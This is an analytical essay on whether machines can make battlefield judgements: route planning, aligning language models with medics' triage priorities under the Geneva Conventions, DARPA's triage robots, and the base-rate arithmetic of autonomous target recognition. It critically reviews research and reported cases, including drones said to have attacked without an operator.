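A route planner treats rubble as rough ground and penalizes routes that cross it, but there may be people trapped underneath. A path that is easy and stable for a heavy tracked vehicle may cross a hollow where people are still alive, and the vehicle's weight could bring it down. An engineer can add a layer to the map for places where survivors may be, just as the Army researchers added one for explosives. But somebody has to supply the information, and in the first hours after a building collapses, usually nobody has it. The planner then ignores the risk to survivors when it chooses a route, as it ignored the danger zones before anyone had assigned them a penalty.

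Civilians are harder to put on a map because they respond to the machine. Residents may run from an approaching robot into a street where soldiers are firing, or follow it because they think it carries food. A planner that predicts each person's path separately, as if the robot were not there, will get both wrong. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause showed in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010) that such a planner can also rate every path through a dense crowd as unsafe and stop the robot. People in a crowd make room for each other, and a planner has to model this to get a robot through. In a war it would also have to predict what frightened people do, from very little data. The company and battalion maps in 4D/RCS show friendly and enemy forces, roads, bridges, towns and obstacles, but the design lists no layer for the people who live in the towns.

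Enemies respond deliberately to how vehicles move. CEPA describes Russian drones lying in wait beside supply roads, and Ukrainian robots with machine guns going out to destroy them before the supply robots arrive. A planner that always takes the best-scoring route makes an ambush easier, because an enemy who has watched a few runs can predict the next one. If w is above 3.6, every vehicle takes route B, and one will eventually hit a mine laid on its ten exposed metres or anywhere else along it. A route that soldiers have to scan in advance has the same weakness along its whole length.

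The soldiers in the example took route A one time in four. The exponential formula reproduces that variety, but the Army robot's planner discarded it by searching for the single best path. A planner could instead pick routes at random, using the same probabilities, so that the enemy would have to cover both roads. Some vehicles would then take the more exposed road with no justification in their cost function, and a commander would have to accept in advance that some of them would be hit there.

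## Can a machine copy a medic's judgement when experts disagree?

An evacuation robot that reaches the far side of the lieutenant's street may find two people bleeding but have room for only one. One is a soldier from the platoon. The other is the enemy gunner who shot that soldier, and the gunner's wound is slightly worse. Triage means deciding whom to treat or evacuate first when help is short. Medics learn protocols that settle many cases, such as treating a blocked airway before a broken wrist. But experienced medics still disagree about when to leave one patient for another, how much danger to accept, and whether it matters who the patient is or what they did.

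DARPA's In the Moment programme is the most direct attempt so far to copy how an individual makes such choices. Engineers usually judge an autonomous system by its error rate, which requires a correct answer to compare with. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) instead defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. The programme tries to predict that willingness from how closely the algorithm resembles the person in traits such as risk tolerance or respect for rules. In triage research, an "aligned decision-maker" is an algorithm tuned to choose as a particular person would. DARPA contrasts this with earlier work on aligning chatbots, which mostly aimed to prevent offensive output.

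### Measuring a medic

McVay, de Visser and colleagues start by giving a medic a series of hard triage choices and scoring the answers on a few attributes. Their paper, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reports tests of four such attributes.

| Attribute | What it measures | What a high scorer might do on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far a person ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Take the soldier, because the gunner did the shooting |
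| Affiliation focus | How far a person ranks patients by their closeness to the person's own unit | Take the soldier, because the soldier belongs to the platoon |
| Personal safety | How far a person puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous | Wait for covering fire before going to either casualty |
| Search or stay | How far a person favours looking for more casualties over treating those already found | Bandage both quickly and go to check the building |

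A medic who chooses the soldier may be blaming the gunner or favouring the platoon. As Ng and Russell warned, the choice alone doesn't show which. To separate the effect of blame from that of unit membership, researchers need further cases, such as a choice between a member of the medic's own unit who caused a crash and a stranger who did not.

McVay and colleagues also tested whether answers given at a desk predict behaviour under stress, by putting people into a virtual-reality emergency where they could move around freely. The earlier scores predicted the order in which people treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to a threat. This is decent evidence that the attributes describe something real about how a person makes decisions, although the participants were in no physical danger.

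### Tuning a language model

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, developed a way to tune a language model without retraining it. Before presenting a scenario, they give the model a prompt that defines one attribute, such as fairness, and describes how someone with a high or low level of it behaves. The model then writes out its reasoning and picks an option.

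Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, Hu and colleagues also take votes, running the prompts for the target level and the opposite level five times each. An option gains a point each time the model picks it under the target prompt and loses one each time the model picks it under the opposite prompt.

Suppose the target is high merit focus. Under that prompt the model takes the gunner three times and the soldier twice. Under the low-merit prompt it takes the gunner four times and the soldier once. The scores are

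gunner: 3 − 4 = −1

soldier: 2 − 1 = +1

so the soldier goes first. The subtraction removes whatever the model tends to choose regardless of the prompt, and leaves the effect of the attribute. It can also give an odd result. In this example, the machine picks the option that lost both votes.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 62 written scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for a current patient, utilitarianism (saving as many people as possible) and moral desert, which is close to merit focus. The best of their four models was Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model from 2023. With no tuning, it matched the high version of an attribute 49% of the time and the low version 51%. The target prompt alone raised this to 80% and 76%, and voting with both the target prompt and its opposite raised it to 83% and 86%. Five votes under the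 target prompt alone brought no gain, so the improvement came from adding the opposite prompt. Another model, Falcon 7B, barely improved with either technique.

The writer of each scenario also labelled its options high or low, and at least one colleague checked the labels. The writers meant the labels to be obvious, so the percentages measure how well a model recognises a trait in a written option. That is much easier than predicting what a real medic would do.

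In one scenario, an ambulance with room for one patient has picked up an armed robber when the crew hears that the shop clerk the robber shot is in equally serious condition. With continuing care set high, the model keeps the robber aboard. Its explanation includes the statement that "it is not appropriate to make judgments about a patient's worthiness of care". *ALIGN* (2025), a later demonstration of tuning by prompt, describes a model with moral desert set high that gives a person who tried to stop a thief priority over the thief, on the ground that this person has more "moral merit". A few lines of text can replace one ethical principle with its opposite, and the model writes a justification either way.

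Even a label that looks obvious can involve a judgement. In another scenario, six casualties arrive and the medic has one inexperienced helper. If the two treat everyone together, all six have a moderate chance of survival. If the medic takes three and leaves three to the helper, three have a high chance and three a low one. Hu and colleagues label splitting the patients the risk-averse choice.

Suppose the chances are 50% for moderate, 90% for high and 10% for low. Each plan then saves three people on average. If one patient's survival does not affect another's, the variance of the number saved is

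together: 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5

split: 6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.54

so splitting is the safer plan for a medic who counts survivors. A medic who dreads leaving three people with a 10% chance each would call the same plan reckless. Both medics could fairly describe themselves as risk-averse, and a profile with one number for risk aversion cannot tell them apart.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, found frequent errors in the original scenarios, revised them and expanded the set to 200. Their method makes the language model build a table before it chooses. The model lists the options and the facts that bear on each, gives every fact a weight, drops those with very small weights, and adds up the rest. The method picks the option with the highest total, and the model writes its explanation from the table. This works like a route planner's cost function, except that a route planner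 picks the lowest total.

On the street, a simplified version might score each patient as

severity of wound + m × merit,

where m is the weight on merit. Suppose the gunner has a severity of 8 and a merit of 0, and the soldier has a severity of 6 and a merit of 10. The two tie when

8 = 6 + 10m,

which gives m = 0.2. At any higher weight, the soldier goes first despite having the less serious wound. Like the price of an exposed metre, this number is easier to challenge than a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

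With plain prompting, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the high version of an attribute in 88% of cases but the low version in only 22%. With the table, it reached about 90% and 68%. These results show that a larger model still has strong tendencies, which a request in the prompt may not overcome. Chen and colleagues compared their method with a majority vote over three answers, but left out the opposite prompt that had greatly improved Hu and colleagues' results, so the comparison doesn't show whether the table or the opposite prompt works better.

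### What the medics preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then picked the target profiles that matched the participant best and worst. The participant reviewed decisions from an algorithm tuned to each profile and from an untuned baseline, and rated their trust in each. An alignment score measured how closely an algorithm's decisions matched the participant's own.

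Participants trusted an algorithm more when its alignment score was higher, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the algorithms differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. In both cases, alignment was associated with about 5% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

When participants also had to choose which of two algorithms they would rather delegate to, they picked the aligned one over the baseline 85% of the time. A one-unit rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned algorithm by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to 73%.

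The 85% looks far more impressive than the correlation, but the two are compatible. A medic who trusts the aligned algorithm only very slightly more than the baseline will still pick it every time, even if the medic's general trust in algorithms depends mostly on other things. A choice between two algorithms also leaves out the option of keeping the decision, which the medic might prefer to delegating to either one.

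It is also unclear how much of the preference comes from copying the individual. McVay and colleagues found that the gap between the aligned and baseline algorithms was larger than the variation among the people they tested. If medics are fairly similar and the baseline algorithm is unlike all of them, a machine tuned to the average medic might do nearly as well as one tuned to each person. Comparing those two machines directly would settle this, and the answer would matter in practice because one average profile is much easier to maintain than a separate profile for every medic.

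Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the programme's tools in October 2025, at a barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the method but gives no results. Researchers measured each participant's attributes, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The attributes included merit and affiliation focus, and the length and quality of life a patient could expect after treatment. The researchers used AI to imitate a lead medic who either shared the participant's priorities or did not, and the participant decided whether to delegate to that medic.

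The British researchers did not tell participants that the lead medic was an AI until the exercise was over. This isolates the effect of shared priorities well, because participants who dislike machines had no reason to rate the medic lower. But a medic in the field would know the advice came from a machine, and some people reject such advice even when it is right. This habit, called algorithm aversion, could easily outweigh an effect as small as the one in the American study.

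### Shared priorities and shared bias

Dstl suggests that greater confidence in delegating could let medics treat larger groups more quickly, and so save lives. The experiments test only whether a medic would hand over the decision. They don't measure survival, which would be difficult because the researchers deliberately chose cases with no agreed right answer.

That choice of cases also makes it hard to tell good reasons for trust from bad ones. A medic who favours their own unit will tend to trust a machine that does the same, and the match will count as a success in the experiment. A second opinion is most useful when the first is wrong, but a machine that copies the medic's priorities will probably make the same mistake. People trust machine advice too much in other settings as well, but designing a machine to share the medic's priorities would add a cause of over-trust.

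There is also some doubt about whose judgement the machine should copy. Turek writes of aligning algorithms with "trusted humans", and Dstl imagines an experienced medic's principles guiding less experienced medics. Yet the experiments favour machines that resemble the person delegating to them. A nervous recruit may prefer a machine that chooses as the recruit would, while the army would rather it followed the priorities of a calm sergeant with twenty years' service. The patient's priorities may differ from both, and McVay and colleagues suggest software that represents them as a possible later use.

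### The law on who goes first

Some of these disagreements have a legal answer. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick soldiers, including enemy soldiers in an army's hands. It forbids treating them worse because of nationality, political opinions or similar criteria, and only "urgent medical reasons" can justify treating one patient before another. Additional Protocol I of 1977 bars any non-medical distinction among the wounded, including civilians. Britain is a party to the protocol, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

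So if the platoon is holding the wounded gunner, and the gunner's wound is both worse and more urgent, the gunner is treated first. In the scoring formula, the law requires m to be zero, along with any weight on belonging to the platoon. Affiliation focus can break the rule even with no enemy present, for example if a medic treats a lightly wounded friend before a badly wounded soldier from another company.

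A medic who acts on merit or affiliation in these cases acts unlawfully, and so does an army that fields a machine to do the same. The army's conduct is arguably worse because somebody chose to set the machine to show favouritism, and it does so with every casualty, whereas a medic's favouritism may be a lapse under pressure.

Defenders of the research could reply that its scenarios mostly concern ties. Dstl, for instance, describes affiliation as a factor when all the injuries are comparable. If two patients are equally urgent, somebody still has to go first, and there is no medical reason to prefer either. This is the best argument for letting a medic's preferences count, but Article 12 makes no exception for ties, so on a strict reading a non-medical preference cannot give anyone priority. A machine that always breaks ties in favour of its own side will also, over hundreds of cases, leave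 enemy casualties waiting longer because of their nationality. Taking the nearest patient first, or choosing at random, avoids both problems.

None of this makes it unlawful to measure merit or affiliation focus. An army could use the scores to find which medics need more training in the rule, which seems a better use than teaching a machine to copy medics' judgement.

The other two attributes raise fewer legal difficulties. Article 12 doesn't oblige a medic to run into gunfire. Article 15 of the same convention requires the parties to take all possible measures to search for and collect the wounded, so a medic who searches and a medic who stays may both be carrying out a legal duty. Medics who agree that only medical reasons count can still disagree about what those reasons imply. One may give the last unit of blood to the patient who will die soonest and another to the patient it is most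 likely to save, and a machine could lawfully copy either medic.

The table in *DecisionFlow* suggests that a machine could be kept within the law by deleting the forbidden columns before it adds anything up. Chen and colleagues describe such a filter for cases where fairness comes first. It keeps the severity of the injury and drops age and social identity. But people who checked each step of the method found that scoring and filtering needed the most improvement. To guarantee that the forbidden columns are deleted, an engineer would have to write the filter as ordinary code instead of leaving it to the language model.

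### Sending robots to find out who is urgent

A machine that ranks patients only by urgency needs information on how urgent each case is. In the Moment's scenarios supply that information in writing. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in November 2026, teams had to obtain it. The scenario in DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) is the first minutes after a disaster or an attack, when there are too many casualties for responders to examine each one. Drones and ground robots look from a distance for signs of severe bleeding, blocked airways and other injuries, and direct medics to the people who most need hands-on care. Actors and manikins play the casualties. In a separate contest, teams used records from trauma centres to predict which patients would need life-saving treatment.

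These tasks have correct answers, such as whether an actor is playing someone with severe bleeding, so DARPA can score a robot's report without asking whether anybody trusts it. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the robot's work is mostly prediction, which leaves more of the judgement to the medic.

Team Chiron, a collaboration that includes Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, gave its robot a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions make which signs likely, with probabilities for the links. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* that they had no suitable data on mass casualties to train it with, so they interviewed three emergency specialists and turned their phrases into probabilities. "Almost always" became 0.8 to 0.95, and a moderate connection became 0.4 to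 0.6. The specialists then reviewed the draft, and the engineers corrected it.

The network can reason from effects back to causes. It contains a probability of 0.7 that a person with a head wound has closed eyes. Suppose that 30% of casualties have head wounds and that 20% of the others also have their eyes closed. When the robot sees closed eyes, the probability of a head wound becomes

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6.

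Observing the face has doubled the estimate from 30% to 60%, even if the robot cannot see the rest of the head. But the network treats each report from the robot's detectors as certain, so if a camera mistakes a squint for closed eyes, the error spreads to every related estimate.

Rusiecki and colleagues analysed two missions from the 2024 event, with 20 casualties and nine things to assess about each, or 180 assessments in all.

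| | Robot's detectors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments attempted, of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Assessments correct, of 180 | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |
| Share of attempts that were correct | 46% | 56% |
| Severe bleeding, correct / attempted | 6 / 12 | 12 / 19 |
| Breathing difficulty, correct / attempted | 5 / 6 | 16 / 19 |
| Head injury, correct / attempted | 0 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
| Competition points, open battlefield | 25 of 132 | 61 of 132 |
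| Competition points, convoy ambush | 16 of 108 | 45 of 108 |

Most of the gain came from answering questions that the detectors had left blank, while the accuracy of each answer rose only modestly. The result for head injuries is striking because the detectors had reported nothing about heads. But Rusiecki and colleagues compared the network only with the detectors, and a rule that always reported "no head wound" might also have scored well. For severe bleeding, which can kill within minutes, the network was wrong in 7 of 19 cases. A medic could use such reports to decide whom to check first, but should not use them to decide whom to skip. The team left out a third mission, a plane crash, because the team's hardware failed before the mission started.

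Chiron came fourth of eleven teams that year. Results in 2025 varied greatly with the setting, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. The overall winner, DART, scored 536 points in an attack on a transport aircraft but only 192 in a night ambush, where three other teams beat it. For the final, DARPA (2026) allowed ten robots per team instead of five, required the robots to work autonomously, and hid some casualties completely behind rubble or smoke.

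The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. Chiron reached the last round, according to Targeted News Service. RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, won after coming third in 2024 and second in 2025, according to the university's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that the team won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. The scenario was a tornado that had just hit an open-air market. Some of the 54 casualties were in cellars, collapsed buildings and cars, while others wandered about asking for help.

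Robots worked alongside human medics in the lane that decided the championship. DARPA's *Systems Competition* gives the scoring formula. Finding casualties quickly counts for 25% of the score, and quick, accurate initial triage counts for another 25%. Two measures of evacuation decisions count for 15% each. The remaining 20% depends on the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treat before they "expire", which is the closest the competition comes to measuring survival.

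A team also earns 15 bonus points if its machines run autonomously at least 60% of the time. If the formula gives a score out of 100, that bonus is worth as much as treating an extra 75% of the severely injured in time, since 15 divided by 0.2 is 75. That weighting may be reasonable for a prize for developing autonomous robots, but an army that used the same formula to choose equipment for its medics would be putting autonomy ahead of patients.

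## Can a machine judge whom it may attack?

The cameras and software that help a rescue robot find a casualty in a ruined street can also help a weapon find somebody to attack. Suppose the platoon's supply vehicle carries a machine gun and has to cover the crossing without a person approving each shot. Its software has to recognise objects like a person, a rifle or an open window. It has to infer whether the person is a lawful target, which depends on who they are, what they are doing, and whether they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. It also has to weigh the probable harm to civilians against the military advantage of shooting. People who discuss "AI targeting" often treat these tasks as one, so they mistake success at recognising objects for success at choosing whom to attack.

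### What a detector outputs

Most such software relies on an object detector, a neural network that engineers train on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. For each new picture, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. For the doorway on the lieutenant's street, the list might be "person 0.94, person 0.91, rifle 0.55". Engineers choose a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it, so it would report the rifle at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer rifles but mistakes more brooms for rifles.

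The score should be read as a probability only if testers have compared it with what the objects really were in similar conditions. Objects that score 0.55 as rifles might be real rifles four times out of five in clear daylight, but only one time in five in dust at dusk.

A second program, the tracker, follows a box from one picture to the next so that a weapon can steer towards it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently Russia and Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only for this last stage, after an operator had chosen the target.

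The labels a machine gives its targets depend on judgements that people make in advance. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) relays the AI company Anthropic's account of a group of Russian freelancers who used its coding tool to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The group trained a classifier on battlefield footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy", with Russian systems on the friendly list. The software could also select targets from a class called "person" and order a drone to detonate without human involvement. The friendly and enemy labels include no category for civilians, such as residents on a bus, and the "person" class does not distinguish a rifleman from a nurse or a child.

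Engineers could train a detector on pictures labelled "fighter" and "civilian". It would learn whatever cues the labellers used, such as clothing, weapons and posture. It would still classify people by appearance, but whether the law permits an attack on someone depends on more than how they look.

### Who counts as a lawful target

Under the law of war, soldiers remain lawful targets even when asleep or unarmed. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Military medics keep their protection even if they carry a rifle to defend themselves and their patients. So even if a machine correctly detects a rifle in a doorway, the person holding it may be a gunner, a medic or a shopkeeper guarding the stock. The unarmed person next to them may be reporting a platoon's position by phone. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat the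 person as a civilian, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

A person's status can also change within seconds. The same protocol forbids attacks on anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. In May 2023, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, a Russian soldier under attack from Ukrainian drones signalled to a camera that he wanted to surrender. The pilots stopped attacking, dropped him a note and used a drone to lead him to their lines.

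An engineer could train a detector to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, and models that combine vision with language can already describe such a scene. But people also surrender by lying down or throwing away a rifle, and some soldiers pretend to surrender in order to attack, which the law bans. If a weapon always held its fire when it detected raised hands, enemy fighters would soon learn to raise their hands to cross a street safely. A soldier in doubt can order the person to stop, turn round or take off their coat, and watch how they respond.

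Wounds are harder to recognise than surrender. A person lying behind a van may be unconscious, hiding or taking aim, and a thermal camera may show much the same warm shape in each case. Even robots designed to look for injuries often get them wrong, as Team Chiron's did. A detector that has only a "person" label does not distinguish the wounded from anyone else, although people who cannot move are the easiest to hit.

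### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose a detector could correctly identify 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. In a district of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are fighters, it would flag 19 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28%, would be correct. A weapon that fired at every alarm would shoot at more than two civilians for each fighter, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise the detector as 95% accurate.

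In general, if p is the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters whom the detector flags, and f the share of civilians whom it flags by mistake, then

share of alarms that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When fighters are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on how often the detector mistakes civilians for fighters. Catching all 20 fighters while still flagging 49 civilians would raise that share from 28% to only 29%. If the detector still missed one fighter but was right about 99.9% of civilians, it would flag about one civilian, and about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

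| People in the area | Right about fighters | Right about civilians | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fighters, 980 civilians | 95% | 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 fighters, 980 civilians | 95% | 99.9% | 19 | about 1 | 95% |
| 2 fighters, 998 civilians | 95% | 99.9% | about 2 | about 1 | 66% |
| 980 fighters, 20 civilians | 95% | 95% | 931 | 1 | 99.9% |

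The last row could describe a stretch of trenches that nearly all civilians have left. A mediocre detector looks excellent there, mostly because a commander has chosen an area with few civilians. In the district in the first row, the same detector, with the same 95% rate, raises mostly false alarms.

A figure of 99.9% is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in a thousand, testers would have to show it about 3,000 civilians without a mistake. Those civilians would have to resemble people in the district where the weapon will operate, and the detector would have to see them in similar light doing similar things, including carrying tools that look like guns.

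Checking the same people repeatedly also produces more false alarms. If the detector checks each of the 980 civilians ten times in a day, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about ten of them at least once. By then it will almost certainly have flagged all 20 fighters, so only about two thirds of the people flagged are fighters. A drone that circles a town for hours makes far more than ten checks, so on the same assumption it would wrongly flag even more civilians.

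### Watching how people respond

One way to improve these judgements is to collect more evidence about each person before deciding. DARPA tried this in its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme, announced in 2018. The programme aimed to identify hostile people in a city before soldiers encountered them, by having robots, drones and fixed sensors watch how people responded to warnings.

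A DARPA scenario shows how this would work. A sensor near an overseas base detects somebody crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone warns them over a loudspeaker, and they run into a building. When somebody comes out of another door, the system confirms that it is the same person and sends a second drone, which detects them heading for the restricted area again. The second drone sets off a flash-bang at a safe distance to get their attention and gives a sterner warning. A third drone flies in front of them and shines a harmless laser dot on them. The person's walk and direction don't change. The system then alerts a human supervisor and summarises what it did and how the person reacted.

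This is closer to what a good sentry does than labelling a single picture is, and a person still makes the final decision. The more differently hostile and harmless people behave, the more their responses reveal. Suppose 80% of fighters ignore a warning, but so do 10% of civilians. If the system warned everyone in the district, 16 fighters and 98 civilians would ignore it, so only 14% of those who kept going would be fighters. If people's responses to a second warning were independent of their responses to the first, about 13 fighters and 10 civilians would ignore both, raising the share of fighters to 57%. But civilians who ignored the first warning because they were deaf or didn't know the language would ignore the second as well. If that were true of all 98, the second warning would lower the share of fighters from 14% to 12%.

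DARPA's scenario starts with somebody already walking towards a base, so fighters are probably less rare among the people it would test. But the warnings change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Anyone might sensibly run away from a drone that has just set off a flash-bang, and an attacker who knows how the test works can turn back at the first warning and try another street.

### Why proportionality has no error rate

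Testers can in principle find out later whether a person in a picture was a fighter, and so count a detector's mistakes. Proportionality offers nothing of the kind. Written as a formula, the rule would allow an attack only if

H ≤ k × A,

where H is the expected harm to civilians, A is the expected military advantage, and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Software can help with H. If two residents are standing in the doorway and each has a 30% chance of dying when the vehicle fires at the window above, the expected number of deaths is 0.6.

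A is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the rest of the battle. Silencing the gunner matters a great deal if thirty soldiers have to cross, but very little if the platoon can go round or if two more gunners cover the same street. No treaty gives a value for k. It plays the same part as w, the weight given to an exposed metre, except that it weighs civilian deaths against progress in a war instead of metres against metres.

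Without an agreed way to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, there is no set of correct answers to train or test a machine on. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the two the same relative values. The law also refers to expected harm, so the outcome of a strike doesn't settle whether it was lawful, and even one that happens to kill nobody may have been unlawful.

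Armies do set numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill about 30 civilians or more. The threshold determined only who had to approve a strike, so one below it could still be excessive. A machine could learn to balance harm and advantage as a particular commander does, much as the In the Moment algorithms copied medics, but it would copy the commander's mistakes too.

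### Arkin's ethical governor

In work for the US Army published between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build all three tasks into one design. He called the design an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the trigger and the weapon's ordinary software, which proposes strikes.

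The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is an enemy vehicle" or "the target is inside the permitted zone". It then checks the strike against two lists that people wrote beforehand, one of prohibitions from the law of war and one of obligations from the mission's orders. The weapon may fire only if the strike breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. Finally, the software searches the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions for a combination that is likely to hit the target without excessive civilian harm, and the weapon doesn't fire if it finds none.

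Arkin's team tested a prototype of the governor in a simulation based on a real event. In July 2006 a US drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters standing in ranks in Afghanistan, and American officers held fire because the group was in a cemetery. The governor held fire as well. But the simulation supplied two facts that are hard to establish in real life, that the men were fighters and that the ground was a cemetery. Officers had also already made the difficult choice when they adopted a rule against firing into cemeteries that was stricter than the law, under which a cemetery can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes.

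Critics object that applying the constraints requires the same judgement they are supposed to replace. A computer can easily apply the rule "never fire at a civilian" once civilians have been identified for it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey points out that Additional Protocol I defines civilians only negatively, as people who are not combatants, which gives a programmer no features to test for. Proportionality has the same problem, because the final search needs a value for k, and the governor can only use the value a person has entered.

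How a programmer words a constraint also determines what happens when recognition fails. A weapon programmed with "do not fire at anyone who has surrendered" fires whenever its detector misses the surrender. A programmer could instead write "fire only after confirming that the person has not surrendered", but the machine would then need proof that no surrender had occurred, and it could rarely fire at a person. Arkin's design is closer to this more cautious wording, since it withholds fire unless something requires it. That is a strength, although an army whose weapon hardly ever fires will be tempted to accept weaker proof.

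The governor is more reliable when it can check a rule against a map or a clock. It can keep a weapon inside a boundary, keep it away from a listed hospital, or stop it from firing after a ceasefire begins. Arkin hoped for much more, including machines that would behave more humanely than soldiers, but that would depend on solving the recognition problems first.

### A platoon leader's argument

Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons will fail in street fighting however much they improve, even with more data and computing power. He accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a war, however, streets are full of rubble and burned-out vehicles, and the enemy hides among civilians who move unpredictably. A child crouching by the road could be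 playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Somebody at an upstairs window could be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. Ramos writes that soldiers use context, behaviour and social cues to work out what these people intend, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

The mistake in his title was a human one. In August 2009, his platoon had been in a firefight in the Khost mountains for twenty hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one by gunshot and one by ricochet.

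Agreement between sources is persuasive only if they could have been wrong separately. Suppose a commander in the district of 1,000 people acts only when two reports agree, and each report is right 95% of the time about both fighters and civilians. If their mistakes are independent, the commander acts against about 18 fighters and 2 or 3 civilians, so 88% of the alarms are correct, compared with 28% with one report. If whatever misled one observer also misleads the other, the second report adds nothing. Ramos had three kinds of report that agreed, and a machine that received them would probably have fired too.

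He concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His case therefore supports his recommendation that a machine inform the decision and a person make it. It doesn't show that a person decides better than a machine would, and he goes too far when he writes that AI "structurally" cannot do what a human does in close combat. One of his examples no longer holds if software can tell laundry from a rifle, and such software is getting better. His argument is strongest when the decision depends on something that can't be seen, such as why the child is crouching there.

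### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The first reports that machines had chosen and killed people concerned Libya, and they remain disputed. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were among the weapons that hunted down retreating forces there in 2020, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that any drone had killed somebody while choosing its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator has to approve each attack.

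A more specific claim emerged in June 2026. Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a one-off test in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and neighbouring Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode", with no connection to an operator and no video sent back. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

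The claim comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who has drones to sell, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially bans AI in the final stage of an attack, so the government has a reason to stay silent. But Kokhanovskyy was admitting to something his country's rules forbid, at a press event its embassy hosted, so he is less likely to have invented it. It seems reasonable to treat the test as probable and the two deaths as an inference from what the later drones saw.

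If the account is right, the machines decided which objects in the area to attack and when. There is no sign that they decided whether anyone was a lawful target. "Everything it sees will be killed" describes a weapon that relies on people to choose a place where everything may be killed. A field on the front line may have been close to such a place, but a few hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. If a soldier had tried to surrender, as the one near Bakhmut had done the year before, no pilot would have been watching.

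The results also fall well short of the sales pitch. The only known hits from ten drones were two soldiers and a truck, and nobody has explained what the other drones hit, if anything. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That is plausible, but a single test with an unknown number of misses is weak evidence either way. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons which send back no video also leave little to examine when judging whether an attack was lawful.

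### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

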